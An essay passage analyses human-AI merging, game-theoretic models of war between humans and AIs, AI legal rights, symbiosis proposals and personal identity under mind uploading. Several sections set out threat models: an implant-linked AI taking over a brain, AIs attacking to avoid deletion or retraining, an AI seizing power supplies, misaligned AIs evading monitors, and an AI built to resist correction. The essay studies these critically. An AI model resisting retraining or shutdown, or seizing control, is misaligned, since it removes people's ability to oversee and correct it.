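Fearon writes that if the sources of strength can be transferred between two sides, the rising side may want to give some to the other to avoid an attack. European states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make matching gains for this reason.

A merger could do something similar. If every improvement in AI also made people stronger, the AI's chance of winning would stay at 0.3. A deal that gave it 0.3 of the stakes would then last, because neither side would ever gain by breaking it. In this case, merging would remove a cause of war without requiring either side to be generous.

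But merging helps only if people's own power grows. If everyone gets an implant but only the machine part improves, a machine with its own aims still goes from a 0.3 to a 0.8 chance of prevailing over the brain it is attached to, so the implant changes nothing in the example. This could easily happen if, as The Conversation's *Merging our brains with machines won't stop the rise of the robots* suggests, brain-machine systems need people less as the technology improves. The interface would also have to arrive before the shift in power, and on present timetables it probably won't.

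If the AI joined to the brain is misaligned, merging moves the conflict inside the person. Musk, quoted by Russell, hopes that after a tight symbiosis the AI "wouldn't be 'other'," because it would relate to the cortex as the cortex relates to the limbic system. But the cortex and the limbic system die together, while an AI that also runs in a data centre would survive the person's death, so it has much less reason to protect that person.

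Russell says human-AI teams fail if their members' objectives aren't aligned. The same is true of the team Altman describes, and he assumes its members are aligned when he says they care about everyone's well-being. In Mohseni's model, a perfectly aligned AI has no conflict with humans, whether or not any of them have merged with it. Most of the peace Altman expects from merging would therefore come from alignment.

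Even with imperfect alignment, merging might increase the losses from war. Goldstein suggests that AIs with physical or partly biological bodies would have "literal skin in the game," which could make it easier to agree on limits. An AI that needed living brains to work would also damage itself by attacking people. In the three-period example, doubling the losses from war to 0.2 lowers what humans expect from attacking to 1.5 and raises the most they can get from peace to 1.8, so they no longer need to attack. However, this depends on the AI continuing to need those brains, and if they mostly slow it down, it has a reason to do without them.

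A link could also reduce private information, but mainly in one direction, because existing implants read the brain and don't show the user what the AI can do. If an AI could read how determined human leaders were, it would know the smallest share they would accept, and could avoid an accidental war by offering barely more than that. If the AI's chance of winning a war were 0.3, humans would get about 0.6 of the stakes, when they might have bargained for nearly 0.8.

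### A peace that leaves people worse off

Avoiding war doesn't guarantee that people do well. Mohseni points out that a bargain guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks failed, and that for humans this could be less than they had before AI existed. In the model, an AI that doesn't care about people will leave them no more than the share of its output that depends on them, plus the share they could destroy in a conflict. Suppose these shares are 0.2 and 0.1. People then get at most 0.3 of all resources, and if they need 0.4 to live as well as they did before, they end up worse off even without a war.

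Merging with machines may not protect the weaker partner. The mitochondria in our cells, for example, descend from separate organisms, but most of their genes have moved to the nucleus of the host cell, which put the host in control. One microbe, *Monocercomonoides*, lost its mitochondrion after it acquired another way to do an essential job. Mitochondria have lasted a very long time in nearly every other complex cell, but mostly because their hosts still need them.

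Merged people would also share the world with AIs that hadn't merged. Mohseni considers a population of AIs that spread in proportion to the resources they keep. Aligned AIs give some of their resources to people, and misaligned ones keep everything unless they're caught. If aligned AIs give away 30% of their resources, while monitors catch half of the misaligned ones and confiscate half of what those have, the misaligned AIs lose only 25% on average and spread faster. An AI tied to a slow human brain might have a similar disadvantage against one that isn't, so merging with a friendly AI wouldn't remove the need to police the others. Merged people could also fight each other, or people who had refused to merge.

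### Brain surgery as self-defence

A brain-computer link could make matters worse by giving a misaligned AI a route into the brain. *How humans will achieve immortality by transcending biology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, concedes that an implant might take over someone's brain and imitate them so that others don't notice. Neuralink's present implant couldn't do this because it sends no signals into the brain, but Kurzweil's interface would have to send a great many.

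Fearon describes a similar problem with strategic territory. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands near Leningrad, largely because the Finns feared that Stalin would use them to press for more. Giving an AI access to the brain could be that kind of concession. People might agree to it to prevent a shift in power, as part of a bargain that is fair at the time, but it could still shift power to the AI by raising its chance of winning each later dispute.

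Russell objects to merging for protection. If people need brain surgery to survive a threat from their own technology, he writes, "perhaps we've made a mistake somewhere along the line." He thinks merging may be technically feasible, since the brain learns to use a robot arm or a cochlear implant without anyone first working out its code, and might learn to use extra memory in the same way. But he argues that developers could avoid the danger by building AI differently. He wants machines to pursue what people prefer while remaining uncertain about what that is, so that they have a reason to ask questions and accept correction.

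A defender of merging can reply that people may already have made the mistake of building a dangerous AI, in which case they might still need to merge to protect themselves. Russell's remark is good advice for people deciding what AI to build, but it doesn't cover what to do once a dangerous AI exists.

Merging with an AI would protect people only if that AI were safe, which depends on somebody having solved the alignment problem. In that case, the AI could probably help defend people without being inside their heads. An implant would still help if it gave people enough extra power to keep up with AI, but nobody has built one that does.

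### Using brain data to align AI

Some advocates think brain interfaces could help solve the alignment problem. In the manifesto *Phase Lock*, Pugnet (2026) contrasts "alignment-by-control," which constrains a machine from outside, with "alignment-by-integration," which connects it directly to human values and intentions. Pugnet expects control to work for only a few more years, and argues that brain interfaces would provide a model of an aligned intelligence, data to train AI on, and a faster connection between people and machines. The faster connection is the weakest part of this case if people can express only about 10 bits per second.

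Using brain recordings as training data is more promising. Developers now align language models partly by training them to produce answers that people rate highly. Donoso (2026), in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that ratings capture only part of how people value things, because what people do reflects only part of what happens in their brains. Donoso, who works for a neurotechnology company, proposes "reinforcement learning from human brain," which would add brain recordings at this stage of training. Recordings are expensive and scarce, so developers would save them for the steps where they might help most. Researchers have already used brain data to improve AI in narrower tasks, such as recognising images, but Donoso's proposal for large general models is theoretical.

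If a brain recording could reveal that a rater was uneasy about an answer they had marked as good, Russell's kind of AI could use this as further evidence about what people prefer. But it would already have a great deal of other evidence, since nearly everything people write and film is about what they want and what upsets them, so it is unclear how much brain data would add.

An AI could also know what people value without caring about it. Russell notes that a machine could understand that its plan was causing problems for people and carry on, because its goal didn't take those problems into account. A misaligned AI with access to people's brains might become better at manipulating them.

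Developers could try to prevent this by rewarding the AI for producing the right brain signals, but a signal is only a stand-in for a person's well-being. Mohseni shows that an AI whose goal is a measurable stand-in is less aligned, for the purposes of bargaining, than it appears. For example, Altman felt a strong pull toward his social media feeds, and it made him less happy. An AI trained on brain recordings of that pull might have learned to show him more of those feeds.

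Even if these problems can be solved, people wouldn't have to merge with machines. Developers could record volunteers' brain activity in a scanner, train the AI on the recordings and give everyone else access to it through a phone. A permanent link would help with alignment only if the AI needed to keep learning from each user's brain, perhaps because people's values differ and change. That might be a good reason for some people to wear a sensor, but it isn't yet a reason to let an AI send signals back to the brain.

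## Could humans and AI cooperate while remaining separate?

A safe AI might be able to help people without being joined to their brains, and there are several proposals for how humans and AI could live side by side. Some rely on trade. Others would give AI values it shares with people, or design it so that no single person can command it. Nearly all assume that each side has something to gain from the other, an assumption that gets harder to defend as AI improves.

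### Why each side might strike first

Peter Salib, an American law professor, and Goldstein, the philosopher who applied Fearon's model of war to AI, argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that the danger of conflict comes from ownership. Under present law an AI belongs to the company that made it, which may delete or retrain it at will. The company will often want to, since an AI whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40 per cent is worth much less than one whose goals overlap by 80 per cent. The threat of deletion or retraining gives the AI a reason to resist. Police and governments would back the company, so the AI also has a reason to disable them.

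Salib and Goldstein model humans and AIs as players in a game in which each side chooses whether to attack or ignore the other. Attacking means trying to permanently disempower the other side. Humans could attack by shutting the AIs down or by retraining them to pursue different goals.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore AIs |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs ignore humans** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

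If humans attack, AIs get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by holding back. If humans don't attack, AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. AIs do better by attacking whatever humans do, and the same is true for humans. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides attack and get 1,000 each, though they would have gotten 3,000 each if both had held back.

Threatening to punish AIs wouldn't help, because an AI that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose. A right not to be switched off looks more promising. Suppose the law forbids companies from deleting an AI but still lets them take most of its work, so that an obedient AI gets 1,500 and humans get 3,500. The AI prefers this to the 1,000 it would get from a war, and humans prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving AIs alone.

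But the arrangement is fragile. If a successful attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, both sides would still be in a prisoner's dilemma, but no such right could resolve it. AIs would need more than 1,000 to obey and humans more than 3,000 to be content, but there would be only 3,999 to share. AIs would also have good reason to doubt that people would keep honouring a right that costs them money.

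### Many small trades

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs three rights that companies already have: to make contracts, to own property and to sue anyone who harms them. Courts can enforce ordinary deals between people and AIs. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to spend on its own goals. A contract not to destroy each other wouldn't work, since no court would be left to enforce it after a breach.

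A contract works by making cheating less profitable. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a buyer and a seller each get 3 units of benefit if they complete a deal and 1 if they don't. A buyer who takes the goods without paying gets 5. The seller can foresee this and refuses to deliver, so both get only 1. If a court would make a cheating buyer pay damages and costs, cheating brings the buyer only 2, and both sides prefer to keep the deal.

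Each trade gives each side only 3, compared with 5,000 from a successful attack, but the two sides can trade repeatedly. After 1,667 trades, each has gained 5,001. If they expect to trade at least that often, neither has a reason to attack a partner who keeps trading.

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs trade** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

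Peace isn't guaranteed even then. A side that expects an attack should still attack, so war remains a stable outcome alongside trade. Salib and Goldstein therefore want humans to grant the rights early, while humans could still force AIs to work for nothing. Giving up that advantage would be a believable sign that humans mean to cooperate.

The calculation leaves out impatience. Salib and Goldstein think including it would generally just raise the number of trades needed, but a sufficiently impatient side would never find trade worth more than an attack. If each trade counts for a fraction *d* less than the one before it, an endless series of trades is worth 3/*d*, which exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is below 0.0006. With one trade a day, peace could survive if both sides discounted the future by less than about 20 per cent a year, but with one trade a month, the limit would be about 0.7 per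 cent. A yearly risk that trade will end, for example because a new government cancels AI rights, has the same effect as impatience.

In the model, an attacker also forfeits whatever it earned from earlier trades. A real AI would keep most of those earnings, so a long history of peaceful trade wouldn't in itself make an attack less attractive, though the prospect of future trade would.

Some evidence suggests that trade between groups of people discourages violence. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading with each other. In a randomised trial, Israelis who received a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But in both cases the groups were human, and neither could copy itself overnight or do all of the other's work more cheaply, as advanced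 AI might.

### What the rights leave out

Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs every right that people have. An AI with a right to improve itself could upset the balance of power very quickly, and one that could copy itself freely might soon outnumber humanity. They would also deny AIs comprehensive privacy, because people who can't tell how strong an AI is may misjudge the chance of winning a war.

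Giving AIs rights would make it possible to impose duties on them. An AI with money and contracts has something to lose, so a court could fine it or ban it from certain kinds of business. The law might then forbid it to buy weapons or improve its own abilities without human oversight, and require it to report how it uses its computing power.

All this applies only to AIs of middling strength. People can control weaker ones anyway, and an overwhelmingly strong one would have little reason to trade. One worry is that a middling AI would use its earnings to become overwhelmingly strong. Salib and Goldstein reply that without rights there would be war straight away, so rights can at worst delay it. They admit that a delayed war could be deadlier. Their reply also depends on the first table being right. If people could have kept control of the AI for another 20 years, giving it rights would have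 lost them that time.

In *From Slaves to Synths*, Chesterman (2026) thinks that most states could make AI a legal person but that none should now. He worries that companies would use AI persons to avoid blame. If a self-driving car were a legal person and injured someone, its manufacturer could tell the victim to sue the car, which owns nothing. He adds that software can already make contracts for its owner without being a legal person.

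The AIs in Salib and Goldstein's scheme would own property, so a victim might be able to collect compensation from them. A company could still give risky work to an AI with very little money, much as people use shell companies. Lawmakers could require insurance or keep the manufacturer liable as well. Chesterman's other point doesn't affect the argument about war, since a contract that software makes for its owner gives the software no stake in keeping the peace.

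### Trading with someone who is better at everything

Repeated trade requires people to have something worth selling. Salib and Goldstein think people might, even if AI becomes better than them at every task, because of comparative advantage. In their example, Alice, a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour, could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, takes an hour and charges $300. Half an hour of Alice's time is worth $500, so she saves $200 by hiring Betty, even though Betty is slower.

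The same reasoning can apply to an AI that is short of chips. Suppose the AI can use an hour on its chips to produce 100 units of research or make 10 repairs to its equipment, while a person can produce 1 unit of research or make 2 repairs in a day.

| | Research | Repairs | Research given up for each repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, one hour of chip time | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Person, one day | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

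The AI gains if it trades less than 10 units of research for each repair, and the person gains if they receive more than 0.5. If they trade at 3 units per repair, the AI gives 6 units for two repairs instead of giving up 20 to do them itself, and the person gets 6 units instead of the 1 they could have produced alone. If the AI became ten times better at research and no better at repairs, it would have to give up 100 units to do each repair itself, so it could offer people far more per repair and still gain.

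Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers. There are infinitely many primes, so it could always use more computing time. It might hire people to look after its servers and pay them in vaccine formulas.

Such cooperation works only if the AI is short of something people can live without, such as specialised chips, and not something they need, such as energy. An AI short of energy would compare the value of a person's work with what it could do with the power that keeps the person alive. Salib and Goldstein accept that such an AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve. They hope that a very capable AI would solve its energy shortage, perhaps with fusion reactors, and run short of chips instead.

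### When a person costs more than they produce

Comparative advantage shows that an AI may do better by trading with a person than by ignoring them, but not that it does better by keeping them alive.

Suppose a person produces 2 units of goods a day, using land and energy that an AI could use to produce 5. Even if the AI took everything the person made, it would lose 3 units a day by keeping the person, so trade alone would give it no reason to do so. Horses were in this position once tractors and lorries became cheap. They could still pull a cart, but for most of them, the work was worth less than their feed.

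People could fare badly even if AIs never attack them. A tenant who earns at most 2 a day can't outbid an AI that would pay nearly 5 for the same land and power. An owner could lease the land to the AI for nearly 5 and live on the rent. If human labour becomes worth very little, people's safety will depend less on their skills than on what they own and whether AIs respect their ownership. Salib and Goldstein point out that trade in resources ends once the AI has bought what it wants, which is a reason to lease rather than sell.

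People might have some value to AI apart from their work. James Lovelock, the British scientist behind the Gaia hypothesis that living things help keep the Earth fit for life, expected electronic beings that think about 10,000 times faster than people. In his 2019 book *Novacene*, he argued that these machines would need a cool planet, just as living things do. The Sun is slowly getting brighter, and living things help keep the Earth cool, partly by removing carbon dioxide from the air. Lovelock concluded that the machines would protect the living world out of self-interest.

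However, plants and algae do the cooling, while people mostly make the planet warmer, so an AI that followed this reasoning might keep the forests and not the people. It might also find a better way to stay cool, such as shades in space. The Sun brightens by only about 10 per cent in a billion years, which gives a fast-thinking machine little reason to spare anyone this century. Lovelock himself didn't expect living things to last for ever alongside the machines.

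A second reply is that the law would protect people. AIs with different goals would need property law to deal with one another, and might not want to weaken it by robbing humans. This is plausible, but the powerful have often denied others the legal protections they kept for themselves. Salib and Goldstein describe how the Portuguese Inquisition went after wealthy merchants of Jewish descent and took their assets. Foreign merchants became reluctant to do business with any Portuguese merchant, since they couldn't recover a debt from someone in the Inquisition's prisons. The merchants' usefulness to Portugal didn't protect them, because the country suffered the losses while the Inquisition kept what it seized and carried on.

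An AI has a better reason for restraint if it is unsure it would win a conflict. If it risked losing 100 units for every 3 it stood to gain, a chance of failure above about 3 per cent would be enough to deter it. So people don't need a perfect off switch. Salib and Goldstein suggest an off switch that might work, or a system that would cripple advanced chip production if an AI took over. But an AI that became certain of winning would no longer have this reason for restraint. An AI might also show restraint because it expects to meet a stronger AI one day and hopes to establish a custom that the strong spare the weak. That would help only if the stronger AI cared about the custom.

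Someone might also hope that AI will be grateful to the people who made it, but that depends on the values developers manage to build into it. People feel gratitude, probably because their ancestors lived in small groups and depended on one another's favours. An AI has no such ancestry, so it would be grateful only if its training made it so.

### Values that both sides adjust

An AI that cared about people wouldn't need them to be useful. In the example above, it would keep the person alive if it valued their life at more than 3 units a day, which might be a trivial sum to a rich AI.

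Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, want humans and AI to arrive at such values together. They see no good reason for a superintelligence to keep conventional human values forever, and they expect it to ask for rights, including privacy and a right to exist. So they think people's values will have to change too. In the slides *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, Zeng calls this the harder part, because AI can revise itself much faster than human minds change.

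The principles come from an earlier paper by Yi Zeng and two co-authors, *Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI* (2023), which expected that humans would probably lose their place at the top of the intelligence pyramid. Zeng and colleagues list some for each side and some for both:

| Who should follow them | Main principles |
|---|---|
| Humans | Respect life, show empathy, respect AI's privacy, avoid bias, take responsibility for what they create, adapt the law |
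| Advanced AI | Show empathy and altruism, ensure safety, respect privacy, avoid misunderstanding humans, share a common morality, accept constraints |
| Both | Respect each other's values, rights and autonomy, accept different kinds of intelligence, collaborate, build mutual trust |

Zeng and colleagues rely on oversight and a conscience of sorts to uphold these principles, which no court or treaty enforces. For oversight, automated tools would look for differences between an AI's values and people's, explain them and help correct them, while people keep the final say. For the conscience, Zeng and colleagues want developers to give AI a sense of self, the ability to work out what others think and feel, and enough empathy to care about it. They compare this to teaching a child, and say it has to start while people can still control AI.

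Both mechanisms have problems, some of which Zeng and colleagues recognise. Oversight gets harder as AI becomes more capable than its overseers. An AI that understands people well may use that understanding to deceive them, so Zeng and colleagues don't want to rely on empathy alone. In early experiments, agents with built-in models of empathy have put others' interests ahead of their own, but this is weak evidence of how a superintelligence would behave. Zeng and colleagues accept that nothing guarantees harmony and that a failure on either side would ruin it.

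It is also hard to tell whether people have changed their minds for good reasons. If AI persuaded everyone that humans deserve less than they now think, the two sides would agree perfectly, but people would be worse off. Zeng and colleagues would presumably call this a failure, but a test for agreement between the two sets of values couldn't detect it. People would need some principle that isn't open to revision, such as a right to stay alive and to reject further changes. Zeng and colleagues mention red lines that AI must not cross, which might serve this purpose, though fixed red lines fit awkwardly with their idea that both sides' values should evolve.

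Xia, in *The Paradigm of Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, similarly proposes replacing alignment with "value symbiosis", based on mutual benefit and mutual recognition. Yamakawa and Endo (2025), in *Emergent Machine Ethics*, contrast keeping AI under human control with seeking an egalitarian relationship, and study ethical norms that different kinds of intelligence might form for themselves. But an equal relationship is easiest to maintain when each party needs the other. If AI no longer needs people, mutual benefit stops protecting them, and mutual recognition lasts only as long as the AI wants it to.

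### AI that answers to no owner

Another argument for symbiosis starts from the danger of AI that does exactly what its operators want. In this argument, an obedient superintelligence would give enormous power to whoever ran it. A government could use it to win wars or put down all opposition. A dictator might later find it convenient to leave more and more decisions to the AI, and lose control of it after all.

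Even if the first operators of an obedient AI were kind, they could change, or someone worse could replace them. The risk of building a badly misaligned AI should fall once developers learn how to avoid it, but the risk from obedient AI would last as long as the AI did, so the total chance of a disaster would keep growing. Laws about who may use the AI wouldn't offer much protection, because a leader who decided to break them would have its help, like a commander whose army always put his wishes above the constitution.

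The proposed solution is to build AI that isn't aligned with any particular person. It would have its own goals, including respect for human and civil rights, and it would resist anyone who tried to take it over. It would improve people's lives, and they would freely accommodate its other preferences to keep the arrangement going. Those preferences might be fairly odd, such as liking certain kinds of art or wanting people not to crowd into big cities.

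Universities offer one model for this. Their norms, such as testing every claim and judging it without regard to who made it, make it harder for a politician to dictate results. Both public and private companies can supply power reliably, which suggests that the AI wouldn't have to belong to the state. The AI would also resemble a constitutional court, but with the means to enforce its rulings.

Such an AI might well be safer than an obedient one in the hands of a tyrant. But if it can refuse a tyrant, it can also refuse an engineer who is trying to fix a dangerous mistake in it. Its designers would have to get its goals nearly right the first time, or give someone the power to correct them. That person would then become a target for bribes and threats. Requiring several independent bodies to approve each change would make this power harder to abuse while still allowing mistakes to be fixed,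 but it would also bring back some of the human control that the proposal tries to avoid.

The plan's timing is also a problem, because racing to be first makes a fatal mistake more likely. The plan has democracies build this AI, preferably before anyone else, and then invite other countries to share the wealth it produces if they adopt democracy and human rights. The philosopher who devised the plan later came to think that AI development might have to slow down radically for the transition to go well.

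The plan is less strange than the word "unaligned" suggests. Someone who uses "alignment" broadly, to mean that an AI's conduct fits what people in general want, could call this AI aligned with humanity instead of with its owner. The same is true of Zeng's empathetic AI. Both proposals therefore depend on solving much of the alignment problem. Salib and Goldstein's proposal requires less alignment, since their AIs' goals could concern only prime numbers, but the peace lasts only while people can make war damaging to the AIs or trade worthwhile for them.

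### Haraway, Hayles and Braidotti

Critical posthumanists have thought about living with machines for longer than most writers on AI. In "A Cyborg Manifesto" (1985), Donna Haraway used the cyborg, part organism and part machine, as an image of what people had already become. She wanted feminists to build alliances without first agreeing on a pure human or female nature. In *Staying with the Trouble* (2016), she urged people to "make kin" with other creatures on a damaged planet, which means taking responsibility for beings whose lives are connected to theirs, whether or not they chose them.

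N. Katherine Hayles opens *How We Became Posthuman* (1999) with Moravec's robot surgeon, and objects to the idea that a mind is information that could leave its body and stay the same. She wants people to embrace information technology without dreaming of unlimited power or immortality outside the body. In *Unthought* (2017), she describes systems in which people and devices interpret information together, such as a city's traffic controllers and their sensors. The people and equipment remain different kinds of thing, and neither could manage the traffic alone.

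In *The Posthuman* (2013), Rosi Braidotti argues for an ethics centred on *zoe*, a life force that runs through humans and other living things. She is suspicious of companies that treat all of nature, including human bodies, as something to sell.

These writers describe how people already live with machines and other species, and recommend better ways to do it, rather than forecasting what will happen. They don't claim that a superintelligence would adopt their ethics, and their arguments give it no particular reason to, so it might not treat people as kin even if they treat it that way.

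Their work is more useful as a criticism of the game at the start of this section, which has only two players, "humans" and "AIs". Haraway and Braidotti would ask which humans are playing. Salib and Goldstein give an example of why this matters. A company that shuts down a misaligned AI benefits from replacing it with a better one, but if the AI fights back, it may fight everybody. Trade could also benefit some people and not others. An AI might keep buying from the few people who own land and power stations, who would then profit greatly from peace, while everyone else had nothing the AI wanted.

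## Would a person survive merging with AI?

Someone who merges with AI to live longer or think better usually expects to be there to enjoy it. That depends on whether the person after the merger is the same individual as the person before, and not just someone very similar. Identical twins may be alike in almost every way, but they are two people, and if one dies, that twin doesn't survive because the other is still alive.

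In *Mind Uploading*, which reprints part of a 2010 paper, Chalmers (2014) asks whether an upload would be conscious and whether it would be the original person. Answering the first question doesn't settle the second, because an upload could be conscious and still be somebody else.

### Theories of what a person is

In *Artificial You* (2019), the American philosopher Susan Schneider argues that nobody can decide sensibly about merging without some view of what a person is. An excerpt from the book, Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019), describes the main theories:

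- Psychological continuity: a person is essentially their memories, their ability to reflect on themselves and, more broadly, their whole psychological make-up.
- Brain-based materialism: a person is essentially the material of their brain and body, and their thinking can't move to a different material.
- The no-self view: there are thoughts and impressions but no self that has them, so nobody exists who could survive or die.

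Most transhumanists accept patternism, a computational version of the psychological continuity theory. On this view, a person is the pattern of information processing in their brain, including how the brain handles the senses, attention, reasoning and memory. Kurzweil compares himself to the pattern water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream. The pattern can last for years even though the water changes every moment.

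*Future Minds* (Schneider, 2008) includes the view that a person is a soul. *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* (Weber, 2025) discusses the view that a person is a living human organism, which lasts as long as its body stays alive.

| Theory | AI module added to an intact brain | Gradual replacement of the brain with equivalent chips | Scan that destroys the brain and body |
|---|---|---|---|
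| Psychological continuity, including patternism | Survives, unless memory and character change too abruptly | Survives | Survives |
| Brain-based materialism | Survives | Dies, though it is hard to say when | Dies |
| Living organism | Survives | Survives while the body lives | Dies |
| Soul | Survives if the soul stays | Survives if the soul stays | Survives if the soul moves to the copy |
| No self | Nobody to survive | Nobody to survive | Nobody to survive |

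Philosophers disagree about which theory is right. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 of them, in which 34 per cent favoured a psychological view and 17 per cent a biological one. Asked about a teletransporter that destroys a person and builds an exact duplicate out of new matter, 38 per cent said the traveller would survive and 31 per cent said the traveller would die. Among those with a psychological view, 67 per cent chose survival and 22 per cent chose death, while among those with a biological view, 12 per cent chose survival and 70 per cent chose death. The organisers repeated the survey in 2020 and added a question about replacing a brain with a digital emulation. More than half of those who answered it chose death, and just over a quarter chose survival.

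### Schneider's duplication argument

Schneider takes her best-known example from *Mindscan*, a 2005 novel by Robert Sawyer. Jake Sullivan has an inoperable brain condition that could strike at any moment. A company offers to scan his brain and load the pattern into an android, which will take over his name and property while the original lives out his days on the moon. Jake lies down in the scanner expecting to wake up as the android. Then the doctor tells him he can get up, and he realises he is still in his original body and still going to die.

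Schneider uses the case against patternism:

1. If patternism is true, anyone with Jake's pattern is Jake.
2. Just after the scan, the man and the android both have Jake's pattern.
3. So both of them are Jake, which would make them one person.
4. But they are two people, who will go on to live different lives in different places.
5. Therefore, having Jake's pattern isn't enough to be Jake.

She then suggests that survival may also require continuity in space and time. The man on the moon has an unbroken path back to Jake's childhood, while the android's path starts in a laboratory. If survival requires both the same pattern and an unbroken path, no one can survive by being scanned, even if the scan destroys the original and only the copy has the pattern. A patternist who accepts this condition has to regard scanning as a way to make a replacement for oneself.

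The argument against pure patternism is convincing, but the second part of Schneider's case doesn't follow from the first. A patternist could add a different condition, such as requiring that nobody else has a better claim to be Jake. Philosophers call this a closest-continuer theory. On this theory, the man on the moon is Jake, but a person can also survive a scan that destroys the brain, because the upload is then the closest continuer left.

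This oddly implies that if the company had killed Jake on the table, the android would have been Jake rather than a copy of him. Chalmers raises the same worry with Dave, whose brain someone uploads without damaging it. The digital Dave seems to be a copy while the biological Dave is alive, and it is hard to see why destroying the biological Dave should change who the digital one is.

Turner and Schneider (2020), in *Could You Merge With AI?*, give another argument against patternism. A program is abstract, like an equation, and has no location or date. People exist at a particular place and time, and their thoughts make things happen, so a person can't be a program. A patternist can reply that a person is one particular run of the program, which does happen at a place and time. But then two computers running the same program would contain two people, and starting Jake's program in an android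 would create a new person. Patternism would therefore lose most of its appeal to people who want to upload.

Kurzweil seems to have moved in this direction. Mind Matters (2025) reports that in *The Singularity Is Nearer* he accepts that a copy of a person probably isn't that person, but still expects people to survive the gradual replacement of their neurons. Both procedures preserve the pattern, so he must think something else matters too, perhaps continuity.

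The salesman in Sawyer's novel is a patternist, and anyone selling mindscans has a reason to hold that view. In *The Future of the Mind*, Schneider (2019) says that AI companies shouldn't be the ones to decide what form minds take.

### One per cent a month

Duplication is a problem for copying, but at least at first sight it doesn't arise if surgeons replace a brain bit by bit, because there is only ever one Dave and his path through space and time is unbroken. Chalmers imagines that each month they replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain, nearly a billion neurons, with silicon circuits that do exactly what the tissue did. After 100 months, a little over eight years, no brain tissue is left.

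Chalmers argues that Dave survives:

1. Replacing 1 per cent of Dave's brain never turns him into someone else.
2. If no single replacement does so, then all 100 together don't either.
3. Therefore, the man with the silicon brain is Dave.

If someone denies that Dave would survive the first step, Chalmers makes the steps smaller, until the surgeons replace one neuron at a time. People lose neurons throughout their lives, and hardly anyone thinks that losing one could be fatal. Chalmers adds that Dave could stay conscious throughout. If Dave has an unbroken stream of consciousness from the first month to the last, it is uncomfortable to say that he died along the way.

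Patternists will say that Dave survives, since his pattern is the same in month 100 as in month 0. Adding Schneider's continuity condition doesn't change this. Dave also survives if he is essentially an organism, provided his heart, lungs and the rest of his body keep working. If he is a soul, he ends when the soul leaves, and a surgeon couldn't tell whether it had. If there are no selves, Dave never existed, though his friends might still care about what the process does to his thoughts and feelings.

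Someone who thinks that Dave is his brain has more trouble. They could say that he dies in month 1, as soon as silicon enters the brain, but people survive strokes that destroy more than 1 per cent of it. They could say month 51, when most of the brain is artificial, but then one neuron makes the difference between life and death. Or they could pick the month in which surgeons reach the regions that support consciousness, but then his date of death depends on the order of the operations, and he might live for eight years if the surgeons left those regions until last.

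A brain theorist could instead say that survival comes in degrees. Dave would be half gone after 50 months and entirely gone after 100, but there would be no particular month in which he died. Chalmers objects that the ordinary replacement of matter in the brain would then be slowly killing everyone. Kurzweil says that even neurons, which last for years, exchange all their molecules within a month. This is an exaggeration, since the DNA in most neurons lasts a lifetime, but much of the rest is replaced. The brain theorist's best answer is that a living cell rebuilds itself with the same kinds of molecule, whereas a chip is made in a factory and takes over the cell's function. That difference is real, but it isn't obvious why Dave's survival should depend on it.

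### Does the speed matter?

If Dave survives an eight-year replacement, he may also survive a faster one. Chalmers shortens it to hours, minutes and seconds, and finds it hard to say what changes in principle when it becomes instantaneous. Wiley and Koene (2015) go further and argue that gradual replacement and scan-and-copy are equivalent as far as identity is concerned. As Weber reconstructs their argument, it has two parts:

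1. Scanning a brain and building a silicon copy elsewhere is equivalent to replacing all its neurons in place at once. The two differ in how far the new parts are from the old ones, but even a chip that replaces a neuron sits a few microns away from where the neuron was. Any cut-off between microns and light years would be arbitrary.
2. Replacing all the neurons at once is equivalent to replacing them slowly. Someone could start at 1,000 neurons a second, which would take about 1,000 days, and then speed up little by little. Any cut-off here would be arbitrary too.

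So either people survive all these procedures or they survive none. Wiley and Koene think they survive them all.

Weber rejects the second part because it fails for ordinary things. A tree remains the same tree after losing all its leaves and growing new ones, and a car remains the same car if it gets new parts every year. But if a garage throws away the whole car and assembles another of the same model, the result is a different car. On his account, a thing lasts only if its earlier states bring about its later ones from within. New parts can take over this causal role, but only after becoming part of the thing by functioning together with the parts already there.

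He illustrates this with an object that has 100 equal parts, in which a new part takes three units of time to become an established one:

| Parts replaced per unit of time | Share of established parts after ten units |
|---|---|
| 1 | 97% |
| 5 | 85% |
| 10 | 70% |
| All at once | None, just after the replacement |

If a chip took three months to settle into Dave's brain, replacing 1 per cent a month would keep the established share at 97 per cent, and the silicon brain at the end would be the same brain he started with. With a scan, the established share would be zero, because none of the original parts helps to run the copy. Weber concludes that it is reasonable to choose gradual replacement over scanning, though he doesn't claim to have proved that replacement works. He also accepts that there may be borderline cases in between, but these don't rule out a real difference, just as having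 borderline cases of heaps of sand doesn't mean there are no heaps.

His account explains why speed might matter, but surgeons couldn't use it to work out how fast is too fast. If a chip becomes an established part of the brain after exchanging signals with its neighbours for three seconds, then replacing 1 per cent of the brain a second is as safe as replacing 1 per cent a month would be if chips took three months to become established. If three seconds is enough, Dave could survive an operation that lasted less than two minutes. Nobody can measure how long a chip takes to become established, because it isn't clear what that involves beyond working properly.

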